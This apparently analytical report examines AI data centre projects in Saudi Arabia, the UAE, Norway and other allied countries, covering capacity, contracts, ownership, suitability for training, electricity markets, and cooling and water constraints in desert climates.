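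The 250 MW contract and the 100 MW at Oxagon total 350 MW, about a fifth of the target for 2027. Humain may have other sites under way, and the Riyadh project would add more, though EnterpriseAM does not give its capacity. Still, Humain would need to find, build and fill more than a gigawatt of further capacity in about a year. None of the reports on its recent deals gives its current operating capacity, which a company would normally publicise if it were large.

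### Humain's customers

In May 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000, for up to 500 MW of computing. Humain also has a 500 MW plan with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A site for xAI could use chips from the Nvidia agreement, so adding the two figures could count the same capacity twice.

The deal that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 is much smaller but more specific. It covers up to 84 MW and about 27,000 chips, which The National breaks down as follows:

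| Capacity | Chips | Customer | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 MW | About 6,000 Blackwell | Humain Cloud | Last quarter of 2026 |
| 50 MW | About 15,000 Vera Rubin | An unnamed American client | June 2027 |
| 20 MW | About 6,000 Vera Rubin | Humain Cloud | July or August 2027 |

The National gives a combined figure of 21,000 Vera Rubin chips for the last two rows, and the split here assumes each chip draws the same power. Humain Cloud rents computing to AI companies, government bodies and businesses. The 70 MW of Vera Rubin capacity, including the American client's share, still depends on final agreements, so only the first 14 MW is close to being contracted. The full 84 MW would be less than 3% of Humain's target for 2030.

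At about the same time, Humain announced that Nebius, which rents out AI computing, had signed a preliminary framework to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon from the last quarter of 2027. EnterpriseAM describes Nebius as the first international anchor customer Humain has named. If so, the xAI plan, which is ten times the size, had probably not yet become a firm contract.

At Oxagon, several contracts will separate the people who use the chips from the people who look after them. Humain is developing the campus with DataVolt, a digital infrastructure company that will own and operate it. Nebius would rent part of the campus and rent out computing to its own customers. An American AI developer that rented computing from Nebius would have no direct agreement with DataVolt, whose staff would control the building. The developer might not choose the site either, unless its contract with Nebius named one.

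| | Humain as a whole | Oxagon |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | 360 MW in the first phase |
| Contracted | Construction of 250 MW, among other deals | Preliminary framework with Nebius for up to 50 MW |
| Under construction | At least 100 MW; work on the 250 MW contract has moved to execution | 100 MW |
| Running | No figure given | 0 MW; Nebius's share due from late 2027 |
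| Owner | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | DataVolt |
| Operator | Varies by site | DataVolt |
| Tenant | Humain Cloud's customers, Aramco and an unnamed American client | Nebius, for up to half of the first 100 MW |
| Intended work | Cloud services, Humain's own models and "advanced AI workloads" | Renting computing to Nebius's customers |

### Training or serving

The partners have not said publicly whether anyone will train a frontier model at these sites, and most of their statements are about serving users. Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, wants the UAE to become an "intelligence exporter" and says services from its planned data centres could reach about four billion people, according to The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). Al Otaiba has also spoken of serving half the world's population. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate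 UAE will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress on the infrastructure and on getting AI adopted in the UAE, which again suggests that the site will serve models to users but does not rule out other uses. There is also some local demand. Gnana (2026), in *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*, reports that Abu Dhabi's state energy company will be the first in its sector to adopt the technology. The agreement shows that OpenAI has a large customer near the site, but that customer's requests may run elsewhere.

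However, local demand alone can't explain a gigawatt of capacity. The UAE has about ten million people, and Stargate UAE would be more than half the size of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Most of its capacity must be meant for users abroad or for OpenAI's own research and training. Peng Xiao says American partners are coming to the UAE for capacity "because we are able to deliver now". A developer that is short of capacity could use it for any of these purposes.

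The first 200 MW would be large enough to train a powerful model. Epoch AI's figures imply that its chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast and fairly imprecise kind of calculation. Suppose that a training run lasted 90 days and achieved 40% of that speed:

- 5 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 = 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second
- 2 × 10²⁰ × 7.8 million seconds = about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations

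California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and this run would use about sixteen times that many. More precise 16-bit arithmetic would halve the speed, but the run would still be well above the threshold. OpenAI could train a larger model at its bigger American sites, so it is unlikely to use Abu Dhabi for its largest runs until more of the gigawatt is ready. Smaller runs and research inference would fit there from the start.

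If the UAE spreads the other 4 GW of the campus over many sites, that part will be less suitable for large training runs, as The National points out, but it could still serve users. Stargate UAE is expected to stay largely as planned, so it remains the most likely place in the UAE for a large run.

There is even less evidence about Saudi Arabia. The unnamed American client's 50 MW is meant for "advanced AI workloads", which could mean training, research or serving. The block is a quarter of the size of Stargate UAE's first part, though it will have newer chips. Nebius's customers could also use their share for anything their contracts allow. Humain develops an Arabic model, ALLaM, and Emirati institutions have produced models such as Jais and K2 Think. Some training of local models is therefore likely in both countries, but that isn't evidence of where OpenAI or another American developer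 will train its best models.

The best-supported guess is that the Gulf sites are mainly for serving users. Approving a site on that assumption is not safe, because a tenant can later switch the chips to training. Serving users also carries a risk. Ellison has promised the world's most advanced models, and if OpenAI serves them from Abu Dhabi, their weights would be held there.

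## Norway and other allied sites

The best-known AI site in a country allied to the United States is at Kvandal, outside Narvik in Norway, about 200 kilometres north of the Arctic Circle. Its name, owner and main tenant have all changed since its launch in July 2025. Norway has meanwhile begun to ration the electricity that attracted data centres there.

### From Stargate Norway to a Microsoft site

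OpenAI launched Stargate Norway with Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a first phase of 230 MW, an ambition to add 290 MW and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker expected to each own half of the site.

According to Nscale (2025), the two owners had committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, under 4% of the eventual 520 MW, and would expand as they signed customers. OpenAI only welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a customer that agrees in advance to buy some of the capacity.

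Microsoft was the first big customer, signing a multi-billion-dollar agreement for Narvik two months after the launch. In April 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that the site would add more than 30,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips for Microsoft in 2027. OpenAI had never closed its own deal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*, and Nscale dropped the Stargate name. OpenAI told ITPro (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, 2026) that it was going ahead in Norway and would work with Microsoft to get computing there. A spokesperson gave Perrigo (*Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost*, 2026) a financial reason: renting through Microsoft would fall under contracts OpenAI already had.

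Nscale also absorbed the joint venture, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, with a stake of about 23% according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). Nscale set up Nordscale Operations to manage the data centre and gave the regional power company, Nordkraft, 49% of it. If OpenAI uses Narvik, its contract will be with Microsoft, Microsoft's will be with Nscale, and the people looking after the building will work for Nordscale. The United States could then instruct an American tenant, but no American company would be in charge of the building.

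Nscale's finances are a further uncertainty. The company grew out of an indebted cryptocurrency-mining business in 2024. It lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода*. Fast-growing companies often make losses, and Nscale has about $100 billion in contracts, but Microsoft and Anthropic account for around 85% of them. Tech.eu cites a forecast by the analyst firm Gartner that 80% of companies of this type will stop operating independently by 2030. A tenant at Narvik should therefore make sure its contract specifies who may take over the building and chips, and whether the tenant can remove its models first.

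### Construction so far

Satellite images from 5 July 2026 showed three buildings under construction. The cooling equipment on the first looked complete, but in *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026), Epoch AI judged that none of the buildings was operating. It expects the first two to be running by the end of the year, with 92 MW of IT power.

Most of this capacity looks more likely to be ready in 2027. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the builder, Hent, has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW and plans to finish them that year. Nscale also gives 2027 for Microsoft's Rubin chips. Part of the site could still open sooner. *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that Nscale's working sites rose from five to seven between the end of August and November. Narvik could be one of the two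 additions, but *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) still described it as under construction on 5 November.

Some reports of delays in Norway concern Glomfjord, a site south of Narvik. The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says* describes Nscale's "flagship site in Norway" as six months late, with only 6.4 of 30 MW running. Jalopnik's *Data Center Builder Puts Construction Workers In Barge* shows that these figures are for Glomfjord, where problems included an electrical fire and leaks in the cooling system. The delays are still somewhat relevant to Narvik, because the same company has fallen behind on a much smaller project.

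The April deal with Microsoft would probably fill all three buildings. Humain expects to need 50 MW for about 15,000 Rubin chips in Saudi Arabia, so 30,000 would need about 100 MW. Funding for the rest of the first phase is less certain. In May, Nscale (2026) announced that five lenders, including Norway's state export-credit agency, had committed $790 million. They might lend the same amount again for a further 115 MW but have not committed to it.

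| | At the launch in July 2025 | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 230 MW, rising to 520 MW | 230 MW, with groundwork for a larger second phase |
| Contracted | Funding for 20 MW | Construction of 100 MW; Microsoft's lease |
| Under construction | Site preparation | 100 MW in three buildings |
| Running | 0 MW | 0 MW in July; no confirmed start since |
| Owner | Nscale and Aker, half each | Nscale |
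| Operator | Not named | Nordscale |
| Tenant | OpenAI, without a firm contract | Microsoft, possibly with OpenAI as its customer |
| Intended work | AI services under European rules | Services for Microsoft's customers |

A site with less power can do as much computing as a larger one if its chips are newer. Epoch AI projects that 92 MW of computers at Narvik could perform 5.25 × 10²⁰ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. That is slightly more than its figure for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, which will have older chips. Narvik could therefore also train a powerful model, although Microsoft speaks only of serving customers.

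### Why electricity is cheap there

Norway divides its electricity market into zones with separate prices. The northern zone has many hydropower plants and few large consumers, and the power lines to the south can carry only part of its surplus. When those lines are full, producers have to sell the remaining electricity in the north.

Suppose northern plants could generate 3 GW, local customers wanted 2 GW and the lines could export another 0.5 GW. The remaining 0.5 GW would have no buyer, so the local price would fall until some plant operators chose to keep their water for later. Perrigo visited a 60 MW hydropower plant near Narvik that had stopped its turbine for this reason. In this example, a new 230 MW data centre could use almost half of the unsold power without new lines to the south.

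Nscale has secured electricity at 3 to 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a European average of 10 cents, according to Perrigo. Epoch AI gives 4 to 5 cents. At the lower price, a site that drew 230 MW all year would save:

- 230 MW × 8,760 hours = 2.01 billion kWh a year
- 2.01 billion kWh × 6 to 7 cents = $121 million to $141 million a year

An analyst told Perrigo that the original plan would cost more than $10 billion, including chips. Spread over a five-year life, that means each month's delay would waste at least $167 million, more than the cheap electricity saves in a year.

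The cold also reduces the electricity needed for cooling. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. In a cold place, outside air or water can carry that heat away for most of the year, with little need for the power-hungry compressors that warmer sites use. Seglsten (2026) reported in July, in *Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann*, that Nscale wants to cool its Narvik site with seawater, using a pumping station and heat exchangers by the harbour at Bjerkvik, and believes this could cut electricity use considerably.

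The saving on electricity would be modest because power is already cheap. For 200 MW of computers, lowering the PUE from 1.3 to 1.1 would save 40 MW, or about $12 million a year at 3.5 cents per kWh. The extra computing capacity is worth more. A 230 MW connection can support 209 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.1 but only 177 MW at 1.3, and the additional 32 MW is enough for nearly 10,000 Rubin chips.

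### Who gets the remaining power

Statnett, Norway's grid operator, estimates the northern power surplus at roughly 1 GW. The Narvik data centre would use about half of that at its full 520 MW. Nscale has also applied for 1 GW at Hemnes, in the Helgeland district, and 140 MW at another site in Narvik municipality, which would bring the total for its three projects to 1.66 GW. Even in June, Hemnes could have got its power only if other applicants dropped out, according to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026).

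Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* gives the position for the whole country in November 2026:

| Stage of connection | Data centre capacity |
|---|---|
| Connected | 0.8 GW |
| Reserved | 4.2 GW |
| In the queue | 10.8 GW |
| Making inquiries | 18 GW |

The total of about 34 GW is well above Norway's peak demand of 25 GW. As in the United States, many of these projects will never be built, but even the reserved capacity is more than five times what data centres have connected today.

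A shrinking surplus would raise prices. The energy analyst Tor Reier Lilleholt told Perrigo he expects northern prices to double within two to three years. He partly blames data centres, but he thinks several unusually wet years have also kept prices too low to last. Twice Nscale's price would still be below today's European average. Rystad Energy projects that Norway's net electricity exports will fall from 14.3 TWh in 2027 to 4.1 TWh in 2030 with normal rainfall. In a dry year the country could become a net importer, with winter prices of around 29 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. The north may stay cheaper than that as long as the power lines to the south remain a bottleneck.

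Norwegian households depend on cheap electricity through long winters, and Norway has built industries such as aluminium and fertiliser on it. Data centres offer fewer jobs in return, with Narvik's municipal administrator expecting about 200 from Nscale's site. In October 2026 the Norwegian Technology Council found that foreign companies owned 90% of the country's data centre capacity and that little of the revenue from their digital services stayed in Norway, according to ServerNews' *Норвегия приостановила приём заявок на подключение новых ЦОД к энергосети* (2026).

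The government's attitude has changed quickly. In February 2025 it set up a national register of data centres, but it also wanted more of them and classed them as critical infrastructure. Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, called the opportunities in Narvik "enormous", according to UiT, the university with a campus there. Builders needed permits only from local authorities. The left-wing politician Lars Haltbrekken complained that the national government could not stop them from using up the country's surplus power, and his party backed a bill that would let the government block projects. Parliament had rejected the bill by June 2026.

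On 9 November the government announced a licensing scheme, and Statnett paused reservations of capacity for new data centres until the scheme is ready. The scheme will favour sites that serve defence, the police, health care and other essential services, according to The Straits Times' *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026). It will restrict access to land and electricity for global cloud companies, including Microsoft. New data centres should also pay the grid costs they cause, and the government may ask them to build gas plants with carbon capture.

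The halt will last until at least August 2027. TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway, but we can’t have all types* reports that it does not affect projects with an approved connection. But according to Rystad Energy, projects with reserved capacity keep their place and still need technical approval before they connect. Statnett has paused those approvals while it decides, among other things, how fast a data centre's demand may change. A limit on this could matter for training, because thousands of chips may start and stop calculating together.

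Nscale's first 230 MW is probably safe if it already has the reservation and the technical approval. The second phase is much less certain, since contractors began the groundwork before the site had its power permit. Hemnes now looks unlikely to be available for years. A developer choosing Norway today should count only capacity that already has a connection agreement.

### What an alliance changes

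Norway is a founding member of NATO, whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, so a government that fired missiles at Narvik would risk a war with the United States. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not members, and Iranian drones hit an Amazon data centre in the Emirates in March 2026. However, the NATO promise lets each member decide how to respond, and it is a weaker deterrent to sabotage that no state admits to.

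Norway also has a border with Russia, a few hundred miles from Narvik. Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian military's Institute for Defence Studies, told Perrigo that data centres would be "ideal targets" and among the first to be attacked in a direct conflict. Such a war is less likely than another round of fighting in the Gulf. An attacker could also cut the long fibre cables that link the region to users farther south. Local hydropower might keep the computers on, so a training run confined to the site could continue, but customers would lose service.

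Intelligence cooperation helps mainly with warnings. Norwegian and American services have worked together since the Cold War, so American officials who learned of a planned break-in or a suspicious employee would know whom to tell, and Norwegian police could then act. But a warning requires somebody to notice the threat, and hackers can attack a poorly protected network in Norway as easily as one in Abu Dhabi.

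Norway's courts offer companies protection against the state. A company can challenge a state order before independent judges, although they will uphold lawful demands for data. Opponents of a project can use the same courts to delay it. The Sámi parliament, which represents Norway's indigenous Sámi people, has already sued the government over earlier plans for a data centre, according to The Arctic Institute.

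November's halt offers limited evidence of how Norway, under political pressure, treats foreign companies. The government announced the change publicly and did not take capacity away from data centres that were already connected, which is reassuring for tenants in finished buildings. But the halt also shows that a friendly government can stop expansion in a day, and that an alliance with the United States does not entitle a cloud company to Norwegian electricity.

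### Britain, Portugal and the Baltic

Britain is an even closer intelligence partner of the United States than Norway, but OpenAI still paused Stargate UK in April 2026, blaming energy prices and the regulatory environment, according to ITPro. OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia had announced the project in September 2025, mainly for "sovereign" work, meaning computing that has to stay under British control.

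Another British project then failed to get power. Microsoft had agreed to lease a 50 MW site at Loughton, near London, with about 23,000 Nvidia chips, according to Orru's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale U.K. data-center deal over power-supply issues*. The local network company told Nscale that it could not supply the site until the early 2030s, and Microsoft withdrew in October 2026. TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026) reports that 315 British data centres were waiting for a total of 73 GW in June. Loughton was a separate project, so its troubles don't prove that OpenAI left because of the grid, but they do show that cheaper electricity alone might not have been enough to get a British site running on time.

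Portugal has larger contracts. Nscale has committed to supply Microsoft with more than 66,000 Rubin chips there from late 2027, according to The Next Web (2026). At Humain's ratio, those chips would need about 220 MW, nearly as much as the first phase at Narvik. An earlier order covers 12,600 chips of the previous generation at the same campus, according to Sacra's *Nscale wins Microsoft sovereign AI deal*, an investor-research page. Portugal is also in NATO and is much farther from Russia than Narvik is, so it may be the better choice for a developer that wants an ally's protection, provided the power and chips arrive on schedule.

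Nokia's *European technology leaders form AI Gigafactory Northern consortium* (2026) describes a plan, also involving Nscale, to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Spreading the computers out would make the group less dependent on any one site, but Finland, Estonia and Latvia all border Russia. The partners have not yet submitted their bid for European support.

Very little of Nscale's planned capacity was operating at the end of August 2026. Its five active data centres had a combined capacity of 55 MW, about a tenth of what it hopes to build at Narvik alone.

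## Power, cooling and water in a desert climate

A site with 1 GW of computers has to get rid of about 1 GW of heat, day and night. Cold air and seawater make this easy in northern Norway, but in the Gulf, summer air can reach 50 °C and cold water is scarce. Engineers can still cool very large sites there, but this takes extra electricity or water, especially in the weeks when air conditioning use is also high. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, calls cooling "the gating factor" on the region's AI ambitions in The National's *How to cool AI data centres in the desert* (2025), though recent modelling suggests that this is too pessimistic.

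### From the chip to the outside air

Heat leaves a liquid-cooled AI chip in four steps:

1. The chip heats a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels inside it.
2. Liquid flows through the channels, picks up the heat and carries it out of the rack.
3. In a heat exchanger, the heat passes through thin metal walls into a second loop of water, which runs through the building. The two liquids never mix.
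4. Equipment outside the building transfers the heat from the second loop to the air.

Heat flows by itself only from something warmer to something cooler, so each cooling loop has to be a few degrees cooler than the one before it. Whatever cools the last loop has to be cooler still. In a hot climate, the total temperature difference available for these steps is smaller.

AI chips are packed so closely together that they need liquid cooling. Removing the 140 kW of heat from one of Nvidia's 72-chip servers takes about 3.3 litres of water a second, or about 12 cubic metres of air a second, if the coolant warms by 10 °C. Most existing data halls in the Gulf have less heat to remove from each rack. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary developing Stargate UAE, runs its Abu Dhabi data centres at an average of roughly 8 kW per rack, according to S&P Global (2025), so their records are a weak guide to how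 an AI site will perform.

Companies often describe liquid cooling as "closed-loop", but the term usually covers only steps 2 and 3, so the site may still evaporate a great deal of water in step 4. Khazna's sustainability director, Elisabetta Baronio, makes this distinction in Khaleej Times' *How UAE prepares AI data centers for heavy rains, extreme heat* (2026). The same distinction applies to Soliman's proposed solution, two-phase immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a liquid that boils as it absorbs heat. Immersion changes how heat leaves the chip, but the heat still has to go into the same hot air.

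### Heat, humidity and dust

The dry-bulb temperature is what an ordinary thermometer shows in the shade. The wet-bulb temperature is the reading when the thermometer's bulb is wrapped in wet cloth and has air blowing over it. Evaporation cools the cloth, and the drier the air, the greater the cooling. The wet-bulb temperature is therefore the lowest temperature that evaporating water into that air can produce.

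The two temperatures can move in opposite directions, as a rough calculation for two kinds of Gulf weather shows:

| | Dry-bulb | Relative humidity | Wet-bulb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry afternoon inland | 47 °C | 15% | About 25 °C |
| Humid night on the coast | 34 °C | 80% | About 31 °C |

Air cooling works worst in the afternoon heat. Evaporative cooling works well then but less well during the humid night, even though the air is 13 °C cooler. Stargate UAE is near the coast, so its designers have to plan for both hot afternoons and humid nights.

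Dust clogs the fins of air-cooled equipment, so the fans work harder, and it gets into the water of cooling towers, which then need more cleaning and flushing. It also blocks filters at data centres that blow outside air into the server room. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) gives 27 °C as an example of the highest air temperature suitable for that method, so it has little use in a Gulf summer.

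### Towers, dry coolers and chillers

An evaporative cooling tower sprays water while fans blow air through it, and the water that evaporates carries heat away. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air over pipes of warm water. A chiller is a large refrigerator. Its compressor moves heat from cooler water to hotter air, so it works in almost any weather but needs much more electricity than the other two. If a chiller moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity, cooling 1 GW of computers takes 250 MW.

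| | Evaporative tower | Dry cooler | Chiller with air-cooled condenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolest water it can supply | A few degrees above wet-bulb | A few degrees above dry-bulb | Well below the air temperature |
| Water use | High | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Electricity use | Low | Low in mild weather, rising steeply in heat | High, and highest in heat |
| Worst conditions in the Gulf | Humid nights | Afternoons of 45–50 °C | Afternoons of 45–50 °C |

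A dry cooler's electricity use rises steeply on hot days because the power a fan needs increases with roughly the cube of its speed. Running it 25% faster takes about twice the power. Operators can reduce this peak by spraying a little water into the incoming air to cool it, as *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) explains. Some large sites already use dry coolers for their liquid-cooled AI servers and add evaporation for the rest. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) estimates that evaporative cooling commonly uses 25–35% less power than dry cooling at the summer peak.

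### What warmer water changes

Old data centres chilled their water well below the temperature of a summer day. New AI servers can accept much warmer water, so the final cooling loop can be hotter than the outside air and lose heat without a chiller. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated liquid-cooled sites in 57 cities through a typical year's weather to find the coolest water supply that would let them run without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year. Water at 33 °C was warm enough for sites with cooling towers, and 49 °C for sites with dry coolers, in every city except Abu Dhabi, which needed 34 °C and 50 °C respectively.

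Abu Dhabi was therefore the hardest of the 57 cities to cool, though only by a degree. The remaining 0.5% of the year is 44 hours, which would fall in the most extreme weather. For those hours, a site would need chillers or have to slow its computers down. A typical year leaves out the worst heatwaves, so a cautious designer would allow for more than 44 hours.

Nvidia's Rubin chips can take cooling water at up to 45 °C, according to Zhang and colleagues. To rely on dry coolers alone, a site in Abu Dhabi would need chips that can take water at 50 °C. A Rubin site there could probably use only dry coolers for much of the year, but it would need evaporative cooling or chillers on the hottest days.

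Warmer water also makes chips less efficient. Measurements of one server at three water temperatures suggest its power rises by about 0.28% per °C. Going from 30 °C to 45 °C would add about 4%, or 40 MW for 1 GW of computers. This extra power counts as IT load, so the site's PUE can improve while its total electricity use rises. Newer chips may behave differently, so a buyer should ask for the supplier's measurements at 45 °C.

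Chilled-water cooling is rarely more efficient than warm-water cooling. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) compared the two systems in Tampa, Florida, which is humid but milder than Abu Dhabi. The chilled-water system had the lower PUE in only 785 hours of the year, and by no more than 0.023. All of those hours combined light load with cool, dry weather, which is less common in Abu Dhabi.

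### Water for 1 GW of computers

Zhang and colleagues estimate that towers use between 0.38 and 2.63 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, depending on the climate and the water temperature, with hot, dry places at the top of the range. At the highest figure, 1 GW of computers running at full load all year would need:

- 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kWh
- 8.76 billion kWh × 2.63 litres = 23 billion litres a year, or 63 million litres a day

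A cooling tower with a warm-water loop would use less water than one with chillers, about 15 billion litres a year. No chillers would add their own heat to what the tower has to remove, and warmer water takes in less heat from the desert air. Removing 1 kWh of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 litres, and the site has to flush out roughly another eighth of that to stop salt building up.

A dry-cooled site with closed loops would use almost no water. It needs water only to fill the loops at the start and refresh them occasionally, according to *Estimating data center water use* (2026).

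The world's data centres used 240 billion litres of water on site in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency report cited by the Greek news site Topontiki. A single 1 GW site with cooling towers could use as much as a tenth of that. It would also use 75 times as much cooling water as all of Khazna's wholly owned sites did in 2025. Those sites used 305 million litres, of which about four-fifths was drinking water and most of the rest was treated sewage.

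Hybrid coolers, which run dry until the air reaches a set temperature and then spray water, fall between the two. In the simulations, median water use across all climates fell from 1.21 litres per kWh to 0.03 when the spray came on only above 30 °C instead of above 1 °C. Abu Dhabi would save much less, because its air is hotter than 30 °C for much of the year. A higher setting, such as 40 °C, would save more water there but put more strain on the dry cooler.

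### The cost of desalination

The Emirates get most of their drinking water by removing salt from seawater. Suppose this takes 4 kWh per cubic metre (1,000 litres), a reasonable assumption for a modern plant that pushes seawater through membranes:

- 23 million cubic metres × 4 kWh = 92 million kWh a year
- 92 million kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = an average of 10.5 MW

That is about 1% of the electricity the computers use. Older plants that boil seawater need several times as much energy, but the total is still small compared with the power that cooling towers can save. If a dry-cooled site of this size used 200 MW for cooling on a summer afternoon, a saving of 25–35% would be 50–70 MW. Pumping the water far inland takes additional energy. Riyadh is about 600 metres above sea level, so lifting each cubic metre there takes at least 1.6 kWh, before losses in the pumps and the long pipeline.

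Dependence on the water supply is a stronger argument against cooling towers than the electricity is. A 1 GW site would use 63 million litres of water a day, more than three times the 5 million gallons (19 million litres) that Brookings gives for a large data centre, as quoted in The National's *Gulf pours billions into water security to boost AI and industry ambitions* (2026). By the same comparison, that is as much as a city of about 170,000 people uses. If the supply stops, the site can keep cooling only until its tanks run dry, and one day's reserve would fill 25 Olympic swimming pools.

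Abdulaziz Alobaidli of Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy told The National that desalination had been reliable for 50 years. The emirate opened a plant this year, is building another at Shuweihat and could add one more if demand required it. The country can also draw water from both the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. In April, however, the government warned that war damage could pollute the sea with oil and chemicals, and desalination plants can't run on badly contaminated water. A data centre that mostly uses dry cooling, with treated sewage for the hottest hours, would be less exposed to this risk than one whose cooling towers use the drinking-water network.

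### Measured efficiency and the summer peak

Gulf sites use more electricity for cooling than most simulations of new designs imply:

| Site or operator | PUE | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), UAE | 1.36 in 2023, 1.27 in 2024, 1.25 in 2025 | Annual average |
| AWS, Bahrain | 1.32 in 2023, 1.33 in 2024 and 2025 | Annual average |
| du, UAE telecoms company | 1.4–1.6 | At full load |
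| Khazna, new Gulf sites | 1.5 or lower | Design limit |
| Zhang and colleagues, all climates | 1.07–1.19 | Simulation |

The first two rows come from AWS's *UAE Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) and *Bahrain Sustainability Fact Sheet*. The du figure comes from Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). Khazna's limit comes from *Khazna publishes first ESG Report, establishes baseline for transparent sustainability reporting* (2026) by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. In a survey by Uptime Institute (2025), 27% of data centres in the Middle East and Africa had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 50–55% in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific.

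These sites mostly hold ordinary servers, and liquid-cooled AI halls should do better. Even so, a PUE of 1.18 now looks optimistic for Abu Dhabi. It may be achievable as a design figure, but the best measured average in the table is 1.25. Khazna's limit of 1.5 allows a much worse result, although some sites may come in well below it.

An annual average also doesn't show the summer PUE, and AWS gives no figures by season. An average of 1.25 could mean eight months at 1.18 and four at 1.39. A site with 1 GW of computers would then need 1.39 GW in August, 140 MW more than at the average PUE. Khazna's cooling equipment used 246,468 MWh of grid electricity in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi data-centre expansion accelerates*. With monthly figures for both cooling and computer electricity use, a tenant could work out the summer PUE.

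### The load on the Emirati grid

The UAE used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used about 3 TWh. The planned 5 GW campus would add far more, but how much depends on what the 5 GW describes:

| Meaning of "5 GW" | Whole-site load | Electricity a year at full load | Share of UAE use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total load | 5 GW | 44 TWh | 25% |
| IT load, PUE 1.18 | 5.9 GW | 52 TWh | 30% |
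| IT load, PUE 1.25 | 6.25 GW | 55 TWh | 32% |
| IT load, PUE 1.5 | 7.5 GW | 66 TWh | 38% |

The difference between the first row and the last is 2.5 GW, which is several large power plants.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects all data centres in the UAE to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, according to *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire release on IT Business Net. The release adds that EWEC, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's power and water, has planned with a similar figure. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE alone would use 10.3 TWh a year at full load and a PUE of 1.18, or 7.2 TWh at 70% load. Either the forecast left out the campus, as the release suggests, or Wood Mackenzie expects much less of it to be running in 2030. If EWEC is still planning for about 6 TWh, new power plants may be ready later than the data centres.

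Annual totals don't show how much spare generating capacity varies by season. In the Gulf, air conditioning drives peak demand in summer, so power plants have spare capacity all winter, and a data centre could use it for months without requiring a new plant. In August those plants are busy, and each extra gigawatt of steady demand needs another gigawatt of supply unless the data centre agrees to cut its use.

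### Solar power through the night

The best-known answer is a solar and battery project by Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, and EWEC. Masdar (2026) says that 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries will supply 1 GW continuously from 2027, at a cost of $6.1 billion. The claim passes a first check:

- 1 GW × 24 hours = 24 GWh of electricity a day
- 24 GWh ÷ 5.2 GW = 4.6 hours of full output from the panels each day
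- 19 GWh ÷ 1 GW = 19 hours of supply from full batteries, before losses

If storage loses a tenth of the energy, full batteries last about 17 hours. That is enough for the batteries alone to cover even the longest night in Abu Dhabi, plus an hour or so at each end when the sun is too low to provide enough power.

The panels have a smaller margin. On an August day they might supply the full gigawatt directly for 11 hours, leaving the batteries to cover the other 13. With the same storage losses, the panels would have to generate 25.4 GWh. If they produced the equivalent of 5.5 hours at full output, a plausible yield for that region, they would generate 28.6 GWh. Dust or heat that cut their output by 11% would use up the whole margin. Dust settles on the panels constantly in the desert, so cleaning them is as important to this project as the batteries.

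The 5.2 GW also measures the panels' direct current, before it is converted to alternating current for the grid, and Energy-Storage.news' *Masdar, EWEC launch world-biggest 24/7 solar PV and battery project* describes the output as "up to" a gigawatt. A site with 1 GW of computers needs more than 1 GW of supply. At a PUE of 1.25, 1 GW is enough for 800 MW of computers.

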